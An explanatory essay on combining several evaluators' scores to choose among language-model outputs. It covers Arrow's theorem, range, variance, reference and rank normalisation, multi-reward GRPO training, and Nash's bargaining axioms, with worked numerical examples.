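# Combining Several Evaluators' Utilities to Choose Among AI Outputs

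## Choosing one AI output when evaluators disagree

Utility aggregation is the problem of using several evaluators' scores to choose one option from a set. It arises in artificial intelligence because a language model can write many answers to the same request, and the people or programs that judge the answers often disagree about which is best. The mathematics comes from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, which goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France and took its modern form in the 1950s with the economist Kenneth Arrow. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that developers who train models on conflicting human judgements should draw on this field, since their training methods already combine those judgements in ways that are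 hard to see and sometimes flawed.

### The formal problem

A user sends a prompt x to a generator, the learned model that writes responses. The generator defines a probability distribution over responses to x, and repeated draws from it produce candidate outputs. The candidates available when the choice is made form the menu. Each of n evaluators has a utility function, with evaluator i assigning the number uᵢ(y) to candidate y and larger numbers to candidates it values more. An aggregation rule takes the menu and the n utility functions and returns either one candidate or a lottery, which is a probability distribution over the candidates. If the rule returns a lottery, the output is drawn at random from it.

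Arrow's framework starts with a given set of alternatives and people, then looks for a procedure (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). With an AI generator, the set of alternatives can change, because sampling again produces different outputs. It is also less obvious what the alternatives are. Conitzer and colleagues consider a small explicit set of responses, which is what most training methods show to evaluators, but also the set of all possible responses, and probability distributions over responses. They argue for distributions because any one answer to a controversial question will leave out considerations on some side of the debate, so a model that always gives the same answer may be unfair.

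In this invented example, three evaluators score four candidates. Evaluators 1 and 2 could be people with different rating habits. Evaluator 3 is a reward model, a program trained to score responses.

| Output | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | −2 |
| B | 9 | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | −0.2 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Evaluators 1 and 2 both rank the outputs A, B, C, D from best to worst. Evaluator 3 has exactly the reverse order.

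### Who the evaluators are and where the choice occurs

The evaluator of a sampled response may be a human annotator, a reward model or a language model acting as a judge, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) lists all three as common sources of preference data. A reward model is a function r(x, y) that maps a prompt and a response to a real number, so that for a given prompt a higher number marks a preferable response. Developers usually train one on comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the training procedure looks for scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as

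P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

Evaluator 3's scores for D and A differ by 4, so under this formula an annotator from the population the evaluator was trained on would pick D over A about 98% of the time. Its scores for C and B differ by 0.2, so the annotator would pick C over B only about 55% of the time. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction, and A's score of −2 does not mean that A is bad in any absolute sense. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) conclude in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* that raw scores are therefore not comparable across prompts, language models or reward functions.

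The simplest way to choose among candidates is best-of-N sampling. The system draws N responses independently from the generator, scores each with a reward model and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as using the reward model to rerank finished outputs, with no further training of the generator. If several evaluators score each response, "the highest score" is undefined until some rule combines their scores.

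Disagreement between evaluators is more explicit when the output is a consensus statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at DeepMind introduced in October 2024 to help people with different political opinions find common ground. A language model writes a set of candidate statements, and a second model predicts a score for how much each participant would like each one. The system then discards the sizes of the scores and keeps only each participant's ranking. It picks a winner from these rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule based on pairwise majorities. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) instead judges a statement by how well it fits the least satisfied participant. It measures fit by how probable the statement is under a language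 model prompted to express that participant's opinion.

In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), language models evaluate one another's answers, and a voting rule merges their rankings. Among the voting rules compared, Kemeny–Young agreed best with human rankings. It selects the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the judges' rankings.

Developers can easily overlook that they are choosing an aggregation rule when they train a reward model. A standard pipeline pools comparisons from many annotators and fits one reward model to all of them. If the annotators differ only through carelessness, this is ordinary statistical estimation of a quantity on which they agree. If they want different things, the fitted score is a compromise among them, and Halpern and colleagues show that under idealised conditions it ranks responses as a classical voting rule would. *Axiom Satisfiability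 of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) also treats fitting a single reward to disagreeing annotators as aggregation. A developer who then runs best-of-N with that reward model has therefore aggregated the annotators' judgements before generating any candidates.

### What the numbers mean

Scores can be ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal scores only rank the outputs from best to worst. If evaluator 1's scores are ordinal, then 10, 9, 5, 0 means the same as 4, 3, 2, 1, and evaluators 1 and 2 are indistinguishable because they rank the outputs in the same order. Cardinal scores also show the relative size of the gaps between outputs. Moving from A to B lowers evaluator 1's score by a tenth of the distance between that evaluator's best and worst outputs, and lowers evaluator 2's score by four tenths of the same distance on evaluator 2's scale.

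The usual way to give the gaps between scores a meaning is to use lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose an evaluator values a lottery at its expected utility, the sum of its possible results' utilities, each weighted by its probability. Then we can check evaluator 1's score of 9 for B, because this evaluator should be indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1, which has expected utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Evaluator 2 scores B at 3.4, so the matching lottery gives A with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

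Preferences over lotteries determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. If u represents an evaluator's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both represent temperature. Two evaluators' preferences therefore don't determine how a point on one scale compares with a point on the other. The encyclopedia's example is two people with the same preferences over three holiday destinations and every lottery over them. The options may range from living hell to a dream come true for one person, and from bad to quite bad for the other.

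The rules that add or multiply scores need them to be cardinal in this sense, but actual scores may not be. A person who rates a response 9 out of 10 has probably not compared any lotteries. The unit of a Bradley–Terry score comes from how consistently annotators pick one response over another, which may not measure how strongly they prefer it.

One requirement on a choice is that it be Pareto efficient, meaning that no available option is at least as good for every evaluator and better for at least one. Checking this for single outputs requires each evaluator's ranking but no cardinal information. All four outputs in the example are efficient, since any switch that is better for evaluators 1 and 2 is worse for evaluator 3. If the rule may return a lottery, however, C is no longer efficient. A fair coin toss between A and D gives evaluators 1, 2 and 3 expected utilities of 5, 3 and 0, while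 C gives them 5, 3 and −0.2.

### Arrow's theorem and the way round it

Working from rankings would avoid the question of scales. The first obstacle, which Condorcet found, is that majority voting on pairs can go in a circle and yield no best response. Suppose one evaluator ranks three responses P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three place P above Q, two place Q above R, and two place R above P.

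Arrow showed that the trouble is general. He asked for a procedure that turns individual rankings into one social ranking and meets five conditions:

- The procedure handles every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every evaluator places one option strictly above another, so does the social ranking.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is Arrow's independence.
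- No single evaluator is a dictator, whose strict preferences always become the social ones.

With two or more evaluators and three or more options, no such procedure exists. The theorem covers procedures that rank every option, but a similar impossibility holds for procedures that only pick a winner, which is all a system needs to do to answer a prompt. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls the first kind social welfare functions and the second kind social choice functions.

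By Arrow's theorem, a procedure that must handle every possible set of rankings will violate at least one of the conditions in some cases, though not every set of rankings causes a problem. In the running example, pairwise majority voting gives the order A, B, C, D without a cycle, by two votes to one at each step. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that, in general, rules based on rankings must relax independence, and that many rules do so in different ways. They give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each elect a different winner.

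Arrow admitted only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. The economist Amartya Sen later extended the framework so that each individual reports numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility still holds if utilities are cardinal but each individual's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the numbers alone do not help.

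In the example, adding the raw scores gives A 13, B 12, C 7.8 and D 3, so A wins. Doubling evaluator 3's scores changes none of that evaluator's preferences over outputs or lotteries, but the totals become 11, 11.6, 7.6 and 5, so B wins. A rule that doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of each evaluator's scores must choose the same output in both cases, which the raw sum does not.

Comparing utilities between evaluators offers a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem. If a one-unit gain counts the same for everyone, summing utilities becomes a permissible rule and meets counterparts of all Arrow's conditions. If one evaluator can be called worse off under output B than another is under output C, a rule that ranks outputs by their worst-off evaluator becomes permissible. If utilities have a meaningful zero point, a rule can also count how many evaluators fall below it. In each case, somebody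 has to decide that the comparison is legitimate. The evaluators' preferences don't settle this, and neither do ratings on a common form, because a B from one grader may be stronger praise than an A from another.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to say what would justify such a decision. They count utilities as comparable when they share a measuring unit outside any one person's preferences. Money can be that unit in simple economic models, where an extra dollar raises everybody's utility by one. They show that, for people who maximise expected utility, three familiar ways of combining utilities are all sums in a common unit and differ only in the unit. The three are the plain sum of utilities that John Harsanyi defended, relative utilitarianism, which first rescales each person's utilities to a common range, and the Nash product, which multiplies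 gains and so amounts to adding their logarithms. Their theory assumes a continuous space of outcomes, which the lotteries over four pieces of text form but the four texts alone do not. When several units qualify, the theory doesn't determine which to use, and the choice must rest on further economic or ethical considerations. I see no obvious counterpart of the dollar for a person and a reward model that score the same paragraph.

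### Three rules and three winners

Range normalisation, a common way to impose a shared scale, rescales each evaluator's scores so that the worst output gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the scores are cardinal, a normalised score is also a probability. Evaluator 2's score of 0.6 for B means that this evaluator values B equally with a lottery that gives A, the evaluator's best output, with probability 0.6 and the worst output otherwise. The last three columns show the sum, product and minimum of each output's normalised scores.

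| Output | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.216 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.1125 | 0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing the sum, which is relative utilitarianism, selects A, whose sum is 0.1 higher than B's. Maximizing the product selects B, with C a distant second. This is the Nash product when gains are measured from each evaluator's worst output. Maximizing the minimum selects C.

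## Putting evaluators' scores on a common scale

Range normalisation resets two arbitrary features of an evaluator's scores, the zero point and the unit. Only the units affect which output has the highest sum of scores, and only the zero points affect which has the highest product, so a developer who has chosen one of these rules needs to justify only one of the two features.

### Unit and zero point

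Suppose evaluator i's score uᵢ(y) becomes aᵢuᵢ(y) + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive. The sum over evaluators is then

Σ aᵢuᵢ(y) + Σ bᵢ.

The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change the winner. The factors aᵢ in the first term act as weights on the evaluators.

The product multiplies gains uᵢ(y) − dᵢ, where dᵢ is evaluator i's zero point. If each evaluator's gains grow by a factor aᵢ, the product becomes

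Π aᵢ(uᵢ(y) − dᵢ) = (Π aᵢ) × Π (uᵢ(y) − dᵢ).

The first factor is again the same for every candidate, so the units don't affect how the candidates compare. Shifting dᵢ can affect the comparison because it changes the ratio between one candidate's gain and another's.

In the running example, adding 100 to all of evaluator 3's scores raises every raw sum by 100, so A still wins. Multiplying evaluator 3's scores by a weight w can change the winner. A wins when w is below 1.625, B wins between 1.625 and 4.75, and D wins above 4.75. C does not win at any weight, because a coin toss between A and D is a Pareto improvement on it, so A or D must have a higher weighted sum.

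If gains are measured from each evaluator's worst output, B has the highest product of gains, at 9 × 2.4 × 1.6 = 34.56. C has 18, and A and D have 0. Doubling evaluator 3's gains doubles both positive products, so B still wins. But moving evaluator 3's zero point from −2 to −4 makes A the winner, with 80 to B's 77.76. Moving it up to −0.5 instead puts A below zero for evaluator 3, which rules A out, and C then beats B by 3 to 2.16.

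The minimum compares one evaluator's gain directly with another's, so the evaluators' scores need a common zero point and a common unit. It selects D on the raw scores, but A after 100 is added to evaluator 3's scores. When gains are measured above the worst output, it selects C, but doubling evaluator 3's gains changes the winner to B. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, also distinguishes the product, which is invariant to scale, from the sum and the minimum. He adds that a raw sum favours whoever has the most magnified utilities, while a raw minimum favours whoever has the most scaled-down ones.

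### Four normalisers

In symbols, range normalisation is

rᵢ(y) = (uᵢ(y) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

Range normalization treats evaluators as equally influential when each has the same largest possible effect on the total. Switching from an evaluator's worst output to its best raises that evaluator's contribution by exactly 1.

Variance normalisation uses the spread of all the scores:

zᵢ(y) = (uᵢ(y) − μᵢ) / σᵢ, where σᵢ² = Σ p(y)(uᵢ(y) − μᵢ)².

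Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of evaluator i's scores, and p(y) is the weight of candidate y, which is 1/4 for each output in the example. Evaluator 1's scores have a variance of 15.5, and the other two evaluators' scores each have a variance of about 2.03. Evaluator 1 therefore accounts for about four fifths of the three variances combined in the raw sum.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended variance normalisation as the best way to give an equal say to different people, or to different moral theories that one person is unsure about. The case is partly geometric. After subtracting their average, an evaluator's scores for m candidates can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. An indifferent evaluator is at the origin, and any other evaluator is at a distance from it proportional to σᵢ. Dividing by σᵢ puts all these other evaluators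 at the same distance from the origin. If their scores are uncorrelated, each also contributes an equal share of the variance of the total.

The scores of evaluators 1 and 2 have a correlation of about 0.94, so together they usually outweigh evaluator 3. Counting both is arguably right if they are two people who agree, but probably wrong if they are two reward models trained on nearly the same data.

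Variance normalisation also reduces one incentive to exaggerate. Under range normalisation, an evaluator can lower its score for a middling output to 0 without weakening its other scores. Under variance normalisation, pushing scores to the extremes usually increases their spread, and dividing by that larger spread shrinks all the gaps between them.

These scores are unsuitable for the product, however, because zero is the average, so every evaluator has some negative scores. In the example, evaluators 1 and 2 both score D far below average, but a program that multiplied the scores without checking their signs would select D because the two negatives make a positive.

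The third approach is to measure distance from a reference output y⁰, such as a default reply. This fixes the zero point, and a second reference y* fixes the unit:

fᵢ(y) = (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y⁰)) / (uᵢ(y*) − uᵢ(y⁰)).

The formula requires every evaluator to prefer y* to y⁰, and it assumes that moving from y⁰ to y* is worth the same to each of them. If y⁰ and y* are particular texts, people can at least debate that assumption. A common shortcut is to let y* be each evaluator's own favourite on the menu, which assumes that everyone's best available improvement on the default is worth the same.

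The last option is to score each candidate by rank, as the number of candidates the evaluator places below it divided by m − 1. Each step down the ranking then counts equally, however large the gap between the evaluator's original scores. Unlike ranks, the other three methods only shift and stretch an evaluator's scores, so they preserve its preferences over lotteries.

The table shows the sum of the normalised scores under each method. In the reference column, C is the default and each evaluator's favourite is the second reference.

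| Output | Range | Variance | Reference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 2.00 |
| B | 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.67 |
| C | 1.45 | −0.36 | 0 | 1.33 |
| D | 1.00 | −1.49 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

A comes first in every column. Under range and variance normalisation, B trails A by about a tenth of the distance between A and D. Under ranks, B trails by a third of that distance, mainly because evaluator 1's slight preference for A over B now counts as a full step.

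### Two awkward evaluators

The methods differ more when an evaluator has unusual preferences. One unusual case is an evaluator who is nearly indifferent. If we divide all of evaluator 3's scores by 100, its best and worst outputs are only 0.04 apart, but range, variance and rank normalisation all return the same numbers as before. That is correct if the evaluator uses a small unit, but wrong, or at least questionable, if it hardly cares which of the four outputs the user gets.

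The four scores can't distinguish these cases, but comparing them with the score of an output outside the menu can. Suppose the evaluator scores a blank reply 10 points below its worst candidate. It would then prefer getting that candidate for certain to a gamble on its best candidate with more than about a 0.4% risk of a blank reply. This is good evidence that it is nearly indifferent between the four candidates. Reference normalisation with a blank reply as y⁰ and some adequate reply as y* would preserve this information by giving the four candidates almost the same score.

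Rescaling tiny differences also magnifies errors. Variance normalisation would turn a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 in the shrunken scores into one of roughly 0.6, more than twice A's lead over B. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a training method that divides a reward by its standard deviation on each prompt. Other things equal, the lower bound on the error of the method's updates is inversely proportional to the reward's variance. The result compares prompts under a single reward, so it applies to several evaluators only by analogy, though both cases involve dividing by a standard deviation. Adding a small constant to σᵢ is a common way to limit the magnification.

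An evaluator might hate one candidate and hardly distinguish the rest, with scores of 0 for A, 10 for B, 9.9 for C and 9.8 for D. Range normalisation gives 0, 1, 0.99 and 0.98, which represents the scores fairly. Ranks give 0, 1, 0.67 and 0.33, which makes the trivial difference between B and D twice as large as the difference between D and A. If the scale instead sets the default, C, to 0 and the evaluator's favourite, B, to 1, then A gets −99, because the unit is the tiny improvement from C to B. The other evaluators' total is unlikely to offset this, so the evaluator in effect has a veto over A. Choosing references from outside the set of candidates can avoid this problem.

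Variance normalisation treats such an evaluator more generously than range normalisation does. Suppose an evaluator scores one candidate 0 and the other m − 1 candidates 1. The variance is (m − 1)/m², so dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 1 into

m / √(m − 1).

Under variance normalisation, an evaluator who singles out one candidate as best or worst and is indifferent among the rest has a gap between their two scores of 2.31 with 4 candidates and 5.2 with 26. An evaluator who likes half the candidates and dislikes the other half always has a gap of 2. Suppose there are 26 candidates and one evaluator wants only candidate A, while two others each like half the candidates, and both like B and dislike A. Range normalisation gives every evaluator a gap of 1, so it selects B by 2 to 1. Variance normalisation selects A by 5.2 to 4.

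A defender of variance normalisation can reply that the lone evaluator has concentrated its influence on one candidate and given up all influence over the other 25. A critic can answer that this may be no sacrifice, because only one output will reach the user. The dependence on m is also a problem when the developer chose how many outputs to sample for the menu.

### Should normalised scores count equally?

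Most of the reasons Aziz collects for normalising utilities are about fairness. If each person distributes a total utility of 1 over the alternatives, each has something like one vote. Under this normaliser, called unit-sum, people who like many outputs give each one a smaller score. Normalising also shifts attention from how much utility people get to what fraction of their own maximum they get, and it stops an evaluator from gaining influence just by multiplying its reported scores. Aziz also gives a technical reason, which he admits is somewhat self-serving for researchers. If utilities are unbounded, there is little hope of proving that a rule achieves a reasonable share of the greatest possible total.

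The main objection to range normalisation is that people differ in how much they care. Suppose one evaluator judges that a medical answer could lead a reader to take a dangerous dose, and another dislikes its long paragraphs. If both score this answer lowest and the same alternative highest, range normalisation gives them equal weight in choosing between the two, even though the difference between their concerns seems to be the most important fact about the case.

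Each evaluator's unit is arbitrary, so a score of −50 from one and −1 from another does not establish which problem is more serious. Nor does it show that the two are equally serious. We know from other sources that a dangerous dose matters more than a long paragraph, and a developer can include that knowledge as an explicit weight on the evaluator that penalises dangerous doses. Others can then see and dispute the weight, whereas summing the raw scores would have set it by accident.

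Another reply is that equality is a principle about power. One person, one vote gives voters equal power without assuming that they all care equally about an election. This argument is persuasive when the evaluators are people with a claim to be heard, but much less so when they are a safety classifier and a style checker, which have no such claim.

A developer can also keep some information about intensity by setting each evaluator's unit once, using many prompts. The style checker would then have little influence on prompts where its scores hardly vary. This requires the unit to mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, so Jacobson, Xie and Frazier's warning about comparing raw reward scores across prompts is relevant here. A unit that varied between prompts would change the evaluator's influence on the choice, whereas adding a different constant to all its scores on each prompt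 would not affect which output is chosen.

Aziz offers a justification that avoids comparing people. An outcome is α-Pareto optimal if no other outcome, after everyone's utility from it is multiplied by α, is still at least as good for all and better for someone. Any outcome that achieves a fraction α of the largest normalised sum has this property. If another outcome were still better after the multiplication, adding up the utilities would show that the first outcome had less than α of the second's sum, and so less than α of the largest. In the example, B's total of 1.9 is 95% of A's, so B is 0.95-Pareto optimal. Multiplying an evaluator's utilities by a constant doesn't affect this property, so the guarantee holds in any unit, though it still depends on the zero point. The guarantee is also weak, because outcomes that favour quite different evaluators can all satisfy it.

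### Evidence from multiple judges

Experiments in *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) bear on whether mixing unscaled scores does harm in practice. The researchers trained a language model to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring the answer to a question. A small judge model used each rubric to score a preferred and a less preferred answer, and the rubric earned more reward if the preferred answer scored higher. The standard version used one judge, and the researchers compared it with several ways of combining five judges.

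All the judges scored answers from 0 to 1, but this does not guarantee that they used the scale alike. The simplest method averaged their scores. Another took a majority vote on which answer was better. A third, the agreement reward, was

R = v̄ − (1 − κ̂),

where v̄ is the fraction of judges who scored the preferred answer higher and κ̂ is Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, limited to values from 0 to 1. The agreement reward and the majority vote use only the direction of each judge's preference. The margin method averaged the differences between the two answers' scores and added a reward for well-formed rubrics.

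The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, which test whether the resulting rubrics lead a judge to the better answer. The last column gives the average over 12 benchmarks for the answering model trained with those rubrics. All figures are percentages.

| Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 46.0 | 44.4 | 69.3 |
| Score averaging | 37.9 | 29.4 | 67.3 |
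| Majority vote | 42.7 | 43.8 | 66.2 |
| Agreement reward | 45.7 | 50.4 | 67.7 |
| Margin and format | 46.2 | 49.3 | 66.4 |

Score averaging produced clearly the worst rubrics. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in the judges' calibration, which can stop the averaged scores from preserving the correct order. This is plausible, but they did not test it, since none of their variants normalised the judges' scores before averaging. The margin method is evidence against this explanation. It averages score differences, which removes each judge's zero point but, like a raw sum, leaves the units unequal, and it still had the highest RewardBench 2 score. Its format reward may have helped, because adding that reward alone with a single judge raised accuracy from 37.2% to 46.0%.

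The harm is also less clear in the trained models. Averaging scores produced a better model than majority voting, and using a single judge produced the best one. Across the experiments, more accurate rubrics did not reliably produce better models. The comparison is therefore a reason to be suspicious of averaged raw scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

### Normalising several rewards in training

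Training with multiple rewards raises the same problem. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each question and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the response's advantage, and training makes responses with positive advantages more probable. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up and then normalise the total.

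Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. This is variance normalisation with the sampled group as the menu. Their example has two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the first response earns nothing, the usual method, which adds the rewards first, gives the second an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Their method gives 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both. It then normalises the advantages over the whole training batch to keep their overall size stable.

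They tested the method on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the tool-use task, one reward ran from −3 to 3 and the other was 0 or 1. Separate normalisation raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within a length limit. Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the new method was more accurate in 10, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1, and it reduced length violations in all 15. The abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" the older method is somewhat too strong.

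Both mathematics rewards were 0 or 1, so different numerical ranges cannot explain those results. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the distinctions that the older method loses. But under the formula for the lone evaluator, separate normalisation also changes the effective weights on the rewards. If one response in a group of 16 breaks the length limit and eight are correct, the gap between meeting and breaking the limit becomes about twice the gap between a correct and an incorrect answer. The experiments do not separate this change in weights from the effect of keeping more detail in the signal.

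*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that normalising each reward separately can distinguish responses with equal raw totals. But any weighted sum of rewards gives some responses equal totals, and normalising changes which ones. The proof shows that the method makes different trade-offs, but not whether they are better.

Normalising only the total of several rewards does not correct for their unequal units. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the quantity that sets the divisor because its numbers are large. *CorrGRPO* proposes computing the divisor from the correlations between rewards, but leaves their total unchanged. This changes the size of a training step, but it would not affect which output is chosen from a menu, because dividing all the totals by the same positive number preserves their order.

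Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of scale most directly in *Two is better than one*. They combined a reward between 0 and 1, for giving the same final answer as other samples, with a measure of the model's confidence whose size depends on the model's vocabulary. Keeping the rest of the training procedure the same, they compared normalising each reward separately by its variance with adding the raw rewards and normalising the total. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 73.0% with separate normalisation and 69.4% without it. When they added the raw rewards, the confidence measure contributed roughly ten times as much to the updates as the other reward. This supports the claim that an arbitrary choice of units can leave an evaluator with little influence, although each result comes from a single training run. They didn't test normalising by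 range or rank, so the result doesn't show that variance normalisation is better than either.

Explicit weights can be less predictable in training than in a single choice. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the rate of length violations on a difficult mathematics benchmark hardly changed under either method. It clearly increased only at a weight of 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than answering correctly. Changing the weight had more predictable effects when they gave the length reward only to correct responses.

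## The Nash product and the axioms that single it out

The product of gains comes from the theory of bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who could cooperate in several ways, such as an employer and a union who both benefit from a wage agreement but prefer different wages. He listed conditions that a reasonable rule for settling such problems should meet, and proved that exactly one rule meets them all. That rule picks the outcome with the largest product of the two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement.

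### Nash's problem and his axioms

A bargaining problem consists of a feasible set S and a disagreement point d. Each point (u₁, u₂) in S gives the two parties' utilities from a possible agreement, and d = (d₁, d₂) gives their utilities if they don't cooperate. Nash set both parties' utilities to zero at disagreement, so their utilities are gains over disagreement.

He assumed that S is compact and convex. A compact set is bounded and contains its own boundary, so some point in it has the largest product. A convex set contains the line segment between any two of its points. Lotteries justify assuming convexity, because two parties who could agree on either of two outcomes could also agree to toss a weighted coin between them. Their expected utilities from the toss lie on the segment between the two outcomes' points.

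In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter possessions. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56.

The four axioms apply to any rule that picks one point from every such problem:

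- Pareto efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome if another is better for both parties. This is weaker than the usual definition, but it is enough for the proof.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties swap places, both get the same gain.
- Scale invariance: changing a party's zero point or unit does not change which outcome the rule picks.
- Contraction independence: removing unchosen outcomes does not change the choice, provided that the disagreement point stays where it was.

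Nash did not list scale invariance separately because he assumed from the start that utilities have no fixed unit. Many economists call his last axiom "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name they also use for Arrow's independence. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers "contraction independence" because it leaves open whether the removed alternatives were irrelevant.

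### Why only the product satisfies them

Suppose at least one outcome benefits both parties, and let (g₁, g₂) be their gains from the outcome that makes the product g₁g₂ largest. The proof shows that any rule satisfying the axioms must pick this outcome.

Dividing party 1's gains by g₁ and party 2's by g₂ turns the outcome (g₁, g₂) into (1, 1), which still has the largest product, now equal to 1. By scale invariance, a rule that picks (1, 1) in the new units picks (g₁, g₂) in the old ones.

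The next step is to show that no feasible point lies above the line v₁ + v₂ = 2, where v₁ and v₂ are gains in the new units. Suppose S contained a point (a, b) with a + b > 2. Because S is convex, it would also contain the point a fraction t of the way from (1, 1) to (a, b). The product at that point is

(1 + t(a − 1))(1 + t(b − 1)) = 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

For small t the middle term is positive and larger in magnitude than the last term, so the product exceeds 1. But 1 was the largest product, so no such point (a, b) exists. This step needs S to be convex. Otherwise S could contain an isolated point such as (3, 0.1), which is above the line although its product is only 0.3. The proof therefore fails for a finite menu of single outputs.

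The triangle T with corners (−k, −k), (2 + k, −k) and (−k, 2 + k) has its longest side on the line v₁ + v₂ = 2, and for large enough k it contains all of S. T is symmetric, so the rule must pick a point (c, c) from it. Points with c > 1 lie outside T, and (1, 1) is better for both parties than any point with c < 1, so the rule picks (1, 1). Nash used a square instead of a triangle, but the argument is the same.

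Finally, we shrink T to S. The point (1, 1) is in S and the disagreement point has not moved, so by contraction independence the rule also picks (1, 1) from S.

Convexity also rules out ties. If (1, 1) and another point (a, 1/a) both had a product of 1, the point halfway between them would have a product of (2 + a + 1/a)/4, which is greater than 1. With n parties, the line becomes v₁ + … + vₙ = n and the proof works the same way.

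We can check this numerically in the running example if we leave out evaluator 2, allow lotteries, and measure gains from each remaining evaluator's worst output. In range-normalised scores, choosing B with probability 5/6 and D with probability 1/6 gives the largest product, with gains of 0.75 for evaluator 1 and 0.5 for evaluator 3. Dividing each evaluator's scores by that evaluator's gain puts A at (1.33, 0), B at (1.2, 0.8), C at (0.67, 0.9) and D at (0, 2). B and D lie on the line where the two coordinates sum to 2, and A and C lie below it.

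### Objections to contraction independence

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the axioms. According to Thomson, Nash expressed misgivings about it in 1953, and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing outcomes can favour one party. In the two-evaluator example, removing A takes away the output evaluator 1 rates highest and nothing that evaluator 3 rates highly. One could argue that this strengthens evaluator 3's position and that the choice should move in its favour, but maximising the Nash product still selects the same lottery. This objection seems weaker for AI outputs than for negotiators. A may be missing only because the generator happened not to produce it, which is a poor reason to favour evaluator 3.

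Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives the product without this axiom, replacing it with a principle of justice called Suppes–Sen dominance. Under this principle, a rule should reject an outcome if another outcome is better for everyone, either as it stands or after the parties swap their utilities.

For evaluators 1 and 3, B gives gains of 0.9 and 0.4, while C gives 0.5 and 0.45. Since units are arbitrary, we can multiply evaluator 3's gains by 1.5, which turns these into 0.9 and 0.6 for B and 0.5 and 0.675 for C. Swapping B's gains gives 0.6 and 0.9, which is better than C for both evaluators, so the rule must reject C. In general, let x and y be two outcomes with gains (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂). Multiplying the second party's gains by λ makes the swapped x better than y for both if

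y₁/x₂ < λ < x₁/y₂,

and such a λ exists exactly when x₁x₂ > y₁y₂.

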